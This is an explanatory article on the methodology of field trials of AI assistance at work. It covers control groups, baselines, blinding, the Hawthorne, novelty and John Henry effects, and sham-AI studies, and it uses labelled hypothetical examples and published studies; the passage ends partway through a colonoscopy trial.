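# Control groups, blinding and baselines in field trials of AI assistance at work

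## What a workplace trial compares

In a field trial of AI assistance at work, some workers get an AI tool, others do not, and researchers compare what the two groups produce. The design comes from agriculture and medicine. Patients in a drug trial can take a pill without knowing whether it contains the drug, but office workers know when they are using a chatbot, and this causes most of the problems with these trials.

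A hypothetical software company has 100 customer-support agents who each resolve about two tickets an hour. It buys a chat assistant that reads a customer's message and drafts a reply, and gives it to 50 of them. The other 50 work as before. All 100 share an office, and everyone knows who has the assistant. Three months later, the agents with the assistant are resolving 15.6% more tickets an hour than those without it. The company wants to announce that the assistant raises productivity by 15.6%, but the true effect in this example is 10%.

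### The same worker, with and without

To measure the assistant's effect on one agent, Dana, the company would need to know how many tickets she resolves in those three months with the assistant and how many she would have resolved in the same three months without it. Statisticians write these numbers as Y₁ and Y₀, and the effect on Dana is Y₁ − Y₀. The company can observe only one of them, because if Dana has the assistant, she doesn't work those months without it, and no amount of data collection will recover her Y₀.

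Her output last quarter is a poor substitute, because both Dana and the product have changed since then. The company also cannot give the assistant to whoever asks for it and use everyone else for comparison. Agents who ask for new software are probably keener or better with computers, so any gap in output would partly reflect those differences. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when people who join one side of a comparison differ from those who don't.

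Drawing lots gets round the problem by giving up on Dana and settling for an average. The gap between the two groups always has two parts:

measured gap = average effect on the agents with the assistant + imbalance

The imbalance is the gap the groups would have shown if nobody had received the assistant. When a lottery decides who gets it, keen and experienced agents are equally likely to land in either group, so the imbalance averages out to zero over all possible draws. The observed difference between the two group averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect, which nobody can observe directly. Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in their critique *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call this result remarkable because it needs so few assumptions. For example, researchers don't need a theory of what makes a good support agent.

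But the same critique is mostly about the lottery's limits. "Zero on average" describes many hypothetical draws, and the company makes only one. Suppose half the agents are veterans who resolve 30% more tickets than newcomers. A single draw will typically leave the two groups about ten percentage points apart in their share of veterans, which alone shifts the measured gain by some 2.6 points, up or down. Statisticians allow for this in the margin of error. They can also reduce that margin by drawing separately for veterans and newcomers, but this requires some prior knowledge of what matters, which the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

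An average gain also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. A 10% mean gain could mean that every agent gained 10%, or that half gained 20% and half gained nothing. And the lottery balances the groups only when the draw is made. Deaton and Cartwright describe a lottery that assigned children to schools teaching in Russian or in English. Richer and better-educated parents who drew a Russian school moved their children to private English ones, so comparing only the families who stayed put would make the English schools look better than they are. Support agents can also quit, ask for a transfer or ignore the tool. Because some agents who get the assistant will never open it, analysts distinguish the effect of assignment (being offered the tool, whether or not it is used) from the effect of use.

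### The control group and the baseline

The 50 agents without the assistant are the *control group*, the people (or in some trials the tasks) that do not get the AI tool under test. They probably still have other tools, such as a searchable help centre and a file of stock replies, and by now they may have an older chatbot. The *baseline* is the alternative against which someone measures a gain, and it can be no AI at all, the usual tools, an older model or the AI working alone.

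For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had designed or were running trials of AI assistance. They distinguish a control condition, which identifies the effect within one study, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing gains across studies or over time. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a measured gain from Copilot is a gain over autocomplete.

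The choice of comparison can change the measured gain considerably. Suppose an assistant raises agents' output by 10% over the help centre and stock replies, and an older assistant already raised it by 6%. A company replacing the older assistant gains only 1.10 / 1.06, or about 3.8%. The word "baseline" adds to the confusion because some researchers use it for workers' output before the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards from a machine-learning workshop, warns that measuring the same people beforehand does not replace a randomized control group.

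### What people do once they know

In an *open trial*, participants know which group they are in. The support team's trial is open, so the agents can react to their group assignment as well as to the software.

Some agents will work differently simply because they are being studied. This is the *Hawthorne effect*, named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers ran experiments on workers in the 1920s. For example, all 100 agents might take shorter coffee breaks because they know management is watching ticket numbers this quarter. A *novelty effect* comes from a tool being new and fades as people get used to it. Agents with the assistant might clear tickets faster for the first three weeks because they enjoy using it, then lose that enthusiasm by the third month. *Principles and Guidelines* puts the two effects under one heading, but a control group helps only with the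 first. Both groups are being watched, so the Hawthorne effect can change the work of either, while the novelty effect is limited to the group with the new tool.

An *expectancy effect*, which doctors would call a placebo effect, is a change caused by what people believe a tool will do. For example, a support agent who has heard that the assistant doubles output might take on a difficult ticket she would normally pass along. The effect can also be negative, as when a sceptic deletes good drafts unread. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have given people sham AI, a system they describe as AI but that gives no real help.

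Agents assigned to work without the assistant may also change how they work. Some put in extra effort to match the group with the tool, for example by skipping lunch. This *compensatory rivalry* makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Others feel they got the worse deal and put in less effort, for example by coasting through the easy tickets. This *discouragement*, called "resentful demoralization" in the methodological literature, makes the assistant look more useful than it is. Ticket counts alone do not reveal which has happened, since a control group that slacks off and a tool that works can produce the same gap.

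The separation between the groups can also break down. *Contamination* occurs when the control group uses the tested tool or a similar one, as when an agent without the assistant pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her phone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who don't get the drug from the researchers probably can't get it at all. *Spillover* occurs when one person's tool affects colleagues who don't have it. For example, an agent uses the assistant to write a very good refund letter and shares the text with her neighbour, whose output also rises. Both examples shrink the measured gain. Spillover can also inflate it if the agents with the assistant race through the simple tickets in a shared queue and leave the hard ones to the control group.

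Longer and more realistic trials have more trouble keeping the control group free of AI's influence, and researchers can only partly prevent this. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the trial, in which workers can admit to using a forbidden chatbot without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Bonuses for good performance make a trial more like real work, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. To limit spillover, researchers can change the *unit of randomization*, meaning whatever they assign by chance, from single workers to whole teams or offices, but this makes the results less precise. If a hundred agents work in ten teams, only ten units are randomized, so the treatment and control groups may differ substantially by chance.

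### Where the 15.6% comes from

In the invented company, each group of 50 agents started at 100 tickets an hour. The AI assistant raised the output of the agents who had it by 10%. Being watched raised everyone's output by 4%. Enthusiasm for the new tool added another 3% in the AI group, and discouragement lowered the control group's output by 2%.

| | Agents with the assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|
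| Before the trial | 100 | 100 |
| Being watched (+4% for both) | 104 | 104 |
| The assistant (+10%) | 114.4 | 104 |
| Enthusiasm (+3%) | 117.8 | 104 |
| Discouragement (−2%) | 117.8 | 101.9 |

The treated group's output divided by the control group's is 117.8 / 101.9, which equals 1.10 × 1.03 / 0.98, a measured gain of about 15.6%. The 4% from being watched raises both groups' output, so it cancels. Without a control group, the company would have compared 117.8 with the old 100 and reported a gain of 17.8%. The control group could not correct for enthusiasm, which affected only the treated group, or for discouragement, which affected only the control group and would not have arisen without one.

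The effect of being watched cancels out only if both groups feel equally watched. If the assistant logs every keystroke, the agents who use it may feel more watched than those who don't.

A larger trial would not have corrected the estimate. With 10,000 agents, chance differences between the groups would matter much less, but the company would still have measured 15.6%, only more precisely. The errors do not always inflate the result. If the control group had responded with 3% more effort instead of 2% less, its rivalry would have offset the treatment group's enthusiasm, and the trial would have measured the correct gain of 10% by accident.

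Medical trials have the same problem when patients can guess which treatment they are taking. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that blinding should spread expectations evenly across both groups. It uses computer modelling to show that when blinding is weak and patients have high hopes for the treatment, expectations concentrate in one group, which inflates the estimated effect and can produce one where none exists. Its test case was a trial of very small doses of psychedelic drugs. Support agents in a trial of an AI chat assistant can see whether they have it, so they know their group without guessing.

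### Who can be kept in the dark

*Blinding* means keeping someone in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Medical researchers long described trials as "double blind" without saying which two parties they meant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on medicine's main guideline for reporting randomized trials, cites a survey of 200 trials with that label in which 18 different combinations of people had been blinded. It recommends naming each role instead. Four roles matter in a workplace trial.

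Workers have to talk to a chat assistant to use it, so a trial cannot blind them without deception. Blinding managers is nearly as hard. The support team's manager walks past the screens every day, and may coach the agents who have the assistant more closely or send them the interesting tickets. A regional manager who sees only ticket totals could stay blinded if nobody mentions who has the assistant.

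Graders are easier to blind. To find out whether replies got better as well as faster, the company can remove the agents' names from a sample, shuffle the replies and send them to outside readers, which is roughly what *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. A practised reader may still recognise a chatbot's prose. The analyst is the easiest of the four to blind. Someone else labels the groups A and B and reveals which is which only after the analyst has fixed the method. Otherwise an analyst who hopes for a good result can pick the month that looks best, or find reasons to drop agents whose results weaken the case.

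Researchers have not settled how much bias an open trial introduces. According to the CONSORT commentary, medical trials that could have used blinding but didn't have usually reported larger effects than blinded ones, though several investigations found no such pattern. Blinding the people who record results also hardly matters when the result is as clear as a death. This is little reassurance for an office trial, because a ticket count depends on how hard people try, even if no grader can fudge it. Blind graders and exact counts therefore don't remove any of the reactions in the table.

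### Is belief part of the product?

Designers of these trials disagree about whether researchers should hide the assistant from the people using it, even if they could. Paskov and colleagues describe the central choice as whether to treat behaviour driven by expectations as a distortion to minimise or as a normal feature of using AI.

Anyone who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to treat workers' enthusiasm as a distortion. Enthusiasm depends on that month's news and on how the boss introduced the tool, so a gain that came from excited staff at one company may not appear among cynical staff at another. Two assistants tested in separate trials can't be compared reliably if one group of workers was more hopeful.

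An employer, on the other hand, will never deploy the assistant to people who don't know they have it. The CONSORT commentary acknowledges a similar problem in medical trials meant to resemble everyday care, where blinding is less realistic because patients in real life know what they are taking. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015) argue in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* that blind trials can also miss part of a treatment's real value. Some treatments work better when patients also change their diet or exercise, and patients may do so only if they believe they are getting the treatment. Similarly, an agent who trusts the assistant might let it handle routine replies and spend her afternoon on the hard cases. If she isn't sure that the drafts come from a working system, she might check every line and save no time. The multiplication in the table assumes that the tool and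 the belief act separately, which would not be true here.

Reactions to an assignment can be large enough that it matters whether a trial is open or blind. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, ran an open and a blind trial of cowpea seed side by side in Tanzania, and farmers' responses to knowing their seed accounted for the entire gain in the open trial. Farmers who knew they had the modern variety did no better than farmers who did not know which seed they had, while those who knew they had the traditional variety did much worse.

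That result affects how to interpret the support team's 15.6%, which is too high whether or not the staff's enthusiasm counts as part of the assistant's effect. If it is treated as a distortion, the gain is 10%. If it counts, the gain is 13.3% (1.10 × 1.03 = 1.133) for as long as the enthusiasm lasts. The remaining 2.3 points come from the control group's discouragement. An employer who gives the assistant to all 100 agents will not get them, because nobody will be left without it.

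## How people act when they know they are studied, 1924 to 2015

In November 1924, engineers began changing the lights in three departments of Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone equipment factory. They were working with a committee of the US National Research Council, which wanted to know whether better lighting made workers faster. The women in these departments assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) or wound wire into coils, so the engineers could measure output by counting finished pieces.

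The engineers changed the lights on Mondays, because the factory closed on Sundays, and told the workers about each change. All three rooms took part until April 1925, but only one did when the tests resumed in February 1926. The engineers kept counting output in the other two until the end of that summer. Finally, they moved the women from the first room into one with blacked-out windows and lowered the artificial light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, before raising it again. The factory's ordinary lamps had given 4 foot-candles. The tests ended in April 1927, and nobody published a proper analysis of the results.

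### How the story grew

The term "Hawthorne effect" comes from a second study in the same factory. *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) re-analysed its data. From April 1927 to June 1932, five women assembled relays in a special test room. Researchers added rest breaks and later removed them, shortened the working day and week, and in the eighth week tied the women's pay to the group's output instead of the plant's average. The women also had fewer types of relay to assemble than their former colleagues, and more freedom to talk. Early in 1928 the company replaced two of the five, apparently for holding back their output. The study had no control group, so any of these changes could explain a rise in output.

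The psychologist John French coined the term "Hawthorne effect" in a 1953 methods textbook. He attributed the rising output of the women in the relay room to their special social position and cited "careful studies" without giving a reference for them. By the 1980s, textbooks stated that output rose with every change, and kept rising even when the researchers brought back the poor lighting and took away the rest breaks and the bonus. This version merges the lighting and relay-room studies, and it is wrong about the relay room, where output fell about 4% below its trend when the researchers took away the rest breaks.

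According to one anecdote from the lighting tests, two women kept up their output in light no stronger than moonlight. In another, an electrician replaced the bulbs with others of exactly the same power, and the women told the researchers whether they preferred the old light or the new. This was an early sham treatment, but it measured only what the women said about the light.

Jones looked for a jump in output in the 24 weeks when a new set of conditions began. All five women produced slightly less in those weeks than in the week before. The fastest went from 72.8 relays an hour to 71.3. He then allowed for rest time, illness, heat waves and problems with materials, and still found no consistent response. His analysis cannot rule out an effect from the overall move from ordinary factory life to special treatment. If the whole five years counts as that single change, the study has one observation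 and nothing to compare it with, so no statistical method can recover the effect.

### The lost lighting data

Scholars believed that the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments had disappeared until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, reported finding them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The first year's results resemble the popular account of the experiments. Output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, while output per worker across the plant was growing 1.4% a year. It fell after the tests paused in April 1925.

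The second year's results fit this explanation less well. The engineers changed the lights in only one room that year. Output there peaked around 20% above its starting level, but it also rose substantially in the other two rooms. When the tests paused again for the summer, output fell in all three. The two rooms with unchanged lighting were an accidental control group, though an imperfect one because they had taken part the year before. The comparison suggests the summer drop was seasonal.

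The daily figures contradict the best-known part of the story. Output jumped just as much on Mondays when the engineers changed nothing as on Mondays when they changed the lamps, because Saturday output was always very low.

Levitt and List did find one pattern that fits a Hawthorne effect. After they adjusted for weather, holidays, defective parts and the general upward trend, output was 3% to 4% higher while tests were running than before they began. This estimate comes mainly from the difference between the first room and the other two, and it disappears when they compare output only within the same room and month. That comparison would still show a sudden response to the start or end of testing, but it could miss a slow build-up of effort, so the data can't rule one out.

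They also ran a subtler test. Workers knew that the engineers controlled the lamps but not the sun, so anyone performing for the engineers should have responded more to changes in lamplight than in daylight. The women did, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

### Being watched, measured elsewhere

Better evidence comes from studies designed to measure the effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 of them, all but one in health research. It excluded the factory data because the managers there had changed so much else. Twelve of the 19 studies found a statistically significant effect of some kind. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, equivalent to raising the share of people who show a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. The ratio was 1.06 for the randomized trials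 alone, and the margin of error included no effect.

Results vary widely around the average. Ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46% of viral cases when nobody was recording them, and in 17% when researchers taped the consultations. Intensive-care staff used hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when they were observed covertly, and on 45% once they knew about the study. But family doctors who reviewed their cases with researchers prescribed antibiotics no differently from doctors who didn't, and academic referees who knew they were in a study wrote no better reviews. The effect can also be short-lived. In one study, patients' ratings of their doctors rose by 13% when a researcher sat in, and returned to normal within 10 to 15 consultations.

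Knowing which behaviour the observer approves of does not clearly explain when people change most, because, as McCambridge and colleagues point out, many of the studies that found no effect fit that explanation too. They concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and recommended that researchers stop using the label without saying exactly what they mean by it.

Being watched can also distort a trial's results when it affects both groups equally. In a 2015 trial, French researchers put posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both groups, while public health data indicated a decrease. This made Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues wonder whether the trial itself had changed behaviour, as they describe in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022). If it had, the control group no longer represented ordinary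 practice, and the posters may have had less room to raise vaccination further.

### Doing what the researcher seems to want

One way being studied might change behaviour is through a *demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. To measure this, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately created the effect in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. They gave some participants a mild hint, saying that they expected people who saw these instructions to work (or invest, or give) more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. A stronger version told participants, "You will do us a favor if" they did more, or less. They reasoned that ordinary instructions contain weaker hints than these, so behaviour without a demand effect should lie between the two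 extremes.

The mild hints shifted behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, moving a typical participant from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The requests for a favour shifted it by 0.6, or to about the 73rd percentile. Unpaid effort on a simple task hardly responded to the mild hints. The mild hints put an uncertainty of around 11% on de Quidt and colleagues' estimate of how much harder people worked for performance pay.

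These figures are more reassuring about anonymous experiments than about offices. According to a World Bank summary, most of the participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they had no continuing relationship with the researchers. A support agent who wants a promotion, and whose manager has just bought an expensive AI assistant, may act more like someone who has been asked for a favour.

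### New machines in the classroom

In studies of film, television and computers in schools, students taught with the new medium usually did somewhat better than students in ordinary lessons. In 1983 Richard Clark, an American educational psychologist, reviewed these studies in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* and argued that the medium was probably not the cause. New media often arrived with new lesson plans and different teachers, and most of the advantage disappeared when the same teacher prepared both versions of the course. Clark thought some of the rest was a novelty effect.

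James Kulik and colleagues reviewed studies of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. In studies that lasted four weeks or less, students taught with computers scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than students taught without them. The gain was 0.3 in studies of five to eight weeks and about 0.2 in longer ones. These were different studies with different students, so the decline might partly reflect something else, such as narrower tests in the shorter studies. Still, a novelty effect would produce this pattern, which is a reason to distrust a trial that ends after a month.

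### The John Henry effect

In 1972, Gary Saretsky described the "John Henry effect", now also called compensatory rivalry, in which a control group tries harder because it is competing with the group given the new treatment. John Henry was a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, beat it and died of the effort. Saretsky was writing about an experiment by the US Office of Economic Opportunity in 18 school districts, which compared ordinary teaching with "performance contracting", in which private firms took over some of the instruction. The firms' pupils learned no more than the others. Saretsky suggested that the control-group teachers had worked harder than usual to outdo the firms.

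In the World Bank's *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?*, the economist David McKenzie examines Saretsky's two pieces of evidence. Maths scores in the control schools were considerably higher in the year of the experiment than in the two years before, and a project director said in an interview that the teachers there "were out to show that they could do a better job". McKenzie objects that a stronger year group or another school reform could also have raised the scores. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged that the experiment gave no basis for a reliable comparison, so there may have been nothing for rivalry to explain.

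McKenzie knew of no convincing example from the four decades that followed. He suspects that the problem is usually small, because for most people, failing to win a place on a programme is one of many brief disappointments. He makes an exception for large, high-profile interventions, and notes that people in a control group often don't need to know they are in one.

Neither point is very reassuring for a trial of AI at work. Colleagues in the same office will find out who has the tool. Saretsky (1975), in *The John Henry Effect*, also thought the reaction would occur when people see an innovation as a threat to their job, pay, status or usual way of working, and a trial of AI creates similar circumstances. A worker who believes the trial will decide whether software replaces her has a strong reason to try to outwork it for three months, but there is still little evidence that people do this.

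### Seeds with and without a label

The Tanzanian seed trial is more informative because Bulte and colleagues could compare farmers who knew which seed they had with farmers who didn't. In 2011 they randomly divided 583 farming households into four groups and gave each household a bag of cowpea seed. Two groups knew whether their seed was a modern or a traditional variety, and the other two knew only that it could be either. Sellers treat the modern seed with a purple powder that protects it from insects, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with it too. When they handed out the bags, 96% of the farmers in the blind groups said they couldn't tell which seed they had. The farmers stored their harvest in a special bag until the researchers weighed it.

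| Average harvest | Modern seed | Traditional seed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who knew their seed | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg |
| Farmers who did not know | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg |

The open trial found a gain of 2.7 kg from the modern seed, while the blind trial found a gain of half a kilogram, which chance could easily explain. Farmers who knew they had the traditional seed planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres, against 342 for those who knew they had the modern seed and 349 for those who were unsure. Farmers who knew they had the modern seed also planted it on better land, with 67% reporting good soil, against 47% of those with the traditional seed. Farmers need not have been discouraged to act this way, since a farmer with several fields has good reason to save the best one for the better seed.

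However, the recorded differences explain little of the result. When Bulte and colleagues adjusted for plot size, labour, soil and fertiliser, the gap between the two groups with traditional seed barely changed. The farmers must have done something else differently that the surveys did not record. Researchers who try to correct an open trial by asking participants how hard they worked are likely to have the same difficulty.

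In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, Berk Özler raised serious objections to an early draft. Farmers who had seen purple seed at the market might have assumed that theirs was modern, whatever the researchers told them. More than 40% of households also dropped out of the analysis, many because they never planted the seed, a decision that could depend on what they knew about it. Özler argued that households that harvested nothing should count as zero kilograms. When he made this change to the draft's figures, the two traditional-seed groups were level and the effect of knowing about the seed disappeared.

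The published figures give a more mixed answer after the same correction, which leaves out households that the researchers never found at home. The open trial then shows 6.3 kg for modern seed against 4.5 kg for traditional, and the blind trial shows 6.2 kg against 5.3 kg. About half of the open trial's gain remains under blinding. Differences of a kilogram or less could be due to chance in groups of about 140, so the trial is good evidence that reactions to a label can matter, but only weak evidence that they explain the whole gain.

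### Randomizing the odds

Even a perfect blind trial would not have shown what the seed was worth, because farmers who are unsure of their seed may not give it the good land it needs. The open trial overstates the seed's value, because it counts the extra harvest that better land would have produced anyway. Chassang and colleagues proposed the *two-by-two blind trial* to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of people's behavior.

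This design randomizes twice. Researchers first split the participants randomly into two arms, and tell people in one arm that they have a low chance of treatment and people in the other that they have a high chance. They then assign the treatment randomly within each arm at exactly those odds, without telling anyone the result. With odds of 20% and 80% and 100 farmers in each arm, 20 farmers in the first arm and 80 in the second would get modern seed. The stated odds change how hopeful people are, and therefore how they behave, while the seed varies independently within each arm.

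The harvests in this table are invented:

| Average harvest | Traditional seed | Modern seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told 20% chance of modern seed | 7.0 kg | 7.5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Told 80% chance of modern seed | 8.0 kg | 10.0 kg | 2.0 kg |

Among farmers with low hopes, modern seed adds 0.5 kg, which is the effect of the treatment alone. Among farmers with traditional seed, high hopes add 1.0 kg (8.0 − 7.0), which is the effect of changed behaviour alone, since these farmers all planted the same seed. Modern seed adds 2.0 kg when hopes are high, 1.5 kg more than when they are low. This extra 1.5 kg is the interaction, the part of the gain that requires both the seed and the effort.

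Chassang and colleagues credit the seed with its own effect (0.5 kg) plus its interaction with effort (1.5 kg), a total of 2.0 kg, because farmers can get neither without the seed. They leave out the 1.0 kg that effort produces on its own. Suppose that farmers told they have a 20% chance of getting the seed behave as if they had no chance, and that those told 80% behave as if they were certain to get it. An open trial would compare 10.0 kg with 7.0 kg and show a gain of 3.0 kg. An ordinary blind trial with even odds, in which farmers change their behaviour halfway, would show a gain of 0.5 + ½ × 1.5, or 1.25 kg.

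When Chassang and colleagues published the design in 2015, nobody had run such a trial, so they approximated one with data from six existing antidepressant trials in which patients had been told different odds of getting the drug. Patients dropped out less often when those odds were 65% to 70% than when they were 50%. With paroxetine, neither the drug nor higher expectations had a detectable effect alone, but together they lowered depression scores by a further 3.4 points on a 40-point scale. With the older drug imipramine, higher expectations alone lowered scores by 5.1 points, and there was no interaction. Each trial had recruited its own patients, and those in the 50% paroxetine trial were less severely depressed to begin with, so Chassang and colleagues call the results only suggestive.

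The design works only if participants don't find out what they received. If a company tells a support agent that she has an 80% chance of getting an AI assistant, the odds stop mattering to her once she opens her laptop and sees whether it is there. Two of the table's four cells are then empty, because nobody works without the assistant while expecting to have it, or with it while doubting that she does. Researchers can no longer separate the effect of behaviour from the interaction. The design might still suit software whose contribution workers can't see, such as a program that assigns tickets to agents. For a chat assistant, researchers would need a substitute that looks and answers like the real thing but doesn't help.

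## Pretend AI and blinded trials, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can easily fake AI that supposedly works in the background, whereas a convincing fake chat assistant is hard to build. They can tell people that a program is adjusting a task to suit them when it is doing nothing, and people have little way of checking. Several teams have used sham AI to measure the effect of belief in AI help alone.

### Word puzzles with an imaginary helper

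Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble 20 words in a web browser, with 45 seconds for each. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty. They told a second group that a program would pick easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and choose puzzles to match their stress level. The third group could see their own webcam picture, but no software analysed it. Everyone got the same puzzles in random order.

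The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed 255, excluding most of the others because they failed a quiz about the system they had just read about. Before starting, people who had heard about the mistake-based program had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group had. The webcam story had a weaker effect, which could have been chance. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the mistake-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%, and chance could explain these differences too. The control group knew that other people had been promised help but showed no sign of discouragement.

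Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people for a second experiment and analysed the results of 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly switched on and 40 without it, and half started with the AI. They also solved five extra puzzles to "calibrate" it. On average, they predicted 24.4 correct answers with the AI and 21.1 without it, a gain of 16%. They solved about 24 of the 40 puzzles both times (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it). Afterwards they still rated their performance higher for the round with the AI.

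Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected to do well solved more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.25 in the first experiment (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This does not show that belief improves performance, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, not the beliefs, and people who are good at word puzzles would reasonably expect a high score.

The second experiment partly avoids this problem because it compares each person with herself. People who expected to gain more from the AI did gain more, with a correlation of 0.28. But they made their second prediction after solving 40 puzzles. Someone who was getting better at the task could correctly predict a better second round, whether or not it was the one with the AI.

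Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a fairer test, and their scores differed by 0.4 percentage points. Kosch and colleagues accept that they found no direct effect on performance, but their experiment could have missed a moderate one. The published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so belief might have raised scores by as much as a tenth or lowered them by almost as much.

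### Telling people to expect little

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations of the AI as well as raise them. They attached electrodes to the fingers of 66 people in a laboratory and told them that an AI would adjust the pace of a task to their stress. Of the 64 people they analysed, 31 had read that the system was reliable and had improved other users' performance. The other 33 had read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed.

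Everyone then did 200 rounds with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off. In each round, a letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two similar letters it had been, such as E or F. People averaged 604 milliseconds and 90.1% correct with the sham AI on, and 611 milliseconds and 89.4% correct with it off. These figures cover 58 people, after Kloft and colleagues excluded six who had not followed the task properly. Practice affected speed more than the sham did, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

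People who speed up usually make more mistakes, so it is odd that these participants became both faster and more accurate. Kloft and colleagues looked for an explanation with a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a quick decision as collecting evidence until there is enough to commit. Someone trying to identify a half-seen letter collects some evidence for E and some for F, and presses a key when the balance in favour of one letter reaches a limit. The model estimates how quickly the evidence builds up, how much of it the person requires, and how long everything else takes, such as moving a finger.

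In the model, people with the sham AI on collected evidence faster and required slightly more of it, which explains how they could be both faster and more accurate. If they had only wanted to go faster, they would have required less evidence and made more mistakes. Earlier research had linked confidence to faster collection of evidence, so Kloft and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more confident.

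There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the analysis of about 22,500 key presses allowed some people to be faster than others but assumed that the AI label affected everyone equally. If each of the 58 people counts as one observation, the 7-millisecond difference has a margin of error of about 15 milliseconds. Second, the effect did not depend on whether people had believed in the AI. Ten of the 64 said afterwards that they had not, and 27 had only partly believed in it. An effect of belief should be weaker in people who don't hold the belief, so something else about the "active" label may have made participants more alert.

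The bad description hardly changed what people expected. Across both groups, people estimated about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. To find out why, Kloft and colleagues gave the bad description to 90 more people online and asked only what they expected. Half of them could not continue until they correctly answered questions about the text. This group expected about 3 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it, while the other half, who could skip past the text, expected about 20 more. Some of the optimism therefore came from people who hadn't taken in the warning.

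Even participants who had understood the warnings about the AI expected to be faster with it. When the researchers asked for reasons, the most common answer was that AI is there to help. One person wrote that "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". These people had formed their opinion of AI long before the experiment, and a paragraph of warnings did little to change it. An employer who tells staff not to expect much from a new assistant will probably not change their expectations much either.

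### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found that students expected to perform better when they believed AI was helping them, but the researchers reliably measured no other effect. The 28 students used an ordinary office mouse to click on targets, each making 675 clicks across three rounds. In one round, they believed that machine learning was smoothing the pointer's movements. In another, they rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly used their pulse and sweat to improve the pointer. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the story more convincing, and none of the students suspected a trick.

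The students' expectations rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each of the AI versions. Their speed, accuracy and ratings of workload and usability did not change reliably. In interviews, some still described the mouse with the supposed machine learning as "smoother" and "faster". Unlike in the word-puzzle experiments, students with higher expectations did not perform better.

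The measured effects are about the same size as those in Kloft and colleagues, though the findings seem to contradict each other. The table shows the change in each experiment when people believed an AI was helping. The mouse figures use a standard score that combines speed and accuracy in bits per second.

| Experiment | People | No AI | Sham AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, mistake-based program | 177 | 70.6% solved | 71.1% solved | +0.7% |
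| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI | 162 | 70.6% solved | 67.6% solved | −4.2% |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 60.8% solved | 61.2% solved | +0.7% |
| Kloft and colleagues, response time | 58 | 611 ms | 604 ms | 1.1% faster |
| von Felten and colleagues, machine learning | 28 | 5.54 bits/s | 5.57 bits/s | +0.5% |
| von Felten and colleagues, fake sensor | 28 | 5.54 bits/s | 5.60 bits/s | +1.1% |

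None of these changes is clearly different from zero if each person counts as one observation. The experiments' results conflict mainly on whether a gain of around 1% is real.

### A colonoscopy trial with a sham detector

These experiments compared sham AI with no AI. To measure what a working tool adds beyond the effect of users' belief in it, researchers have to compare it with a sham, as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo. Kosch and colleagues searched a large archive of computing research and found only four user studies that had done this.

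Doctors in China ran a trial like this during real colonoscopies, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and raises an alarm when it detects something suspicious. In earlier open trials, doctors found more adenomas with the software, but they knew when it was on and may have searched differently.

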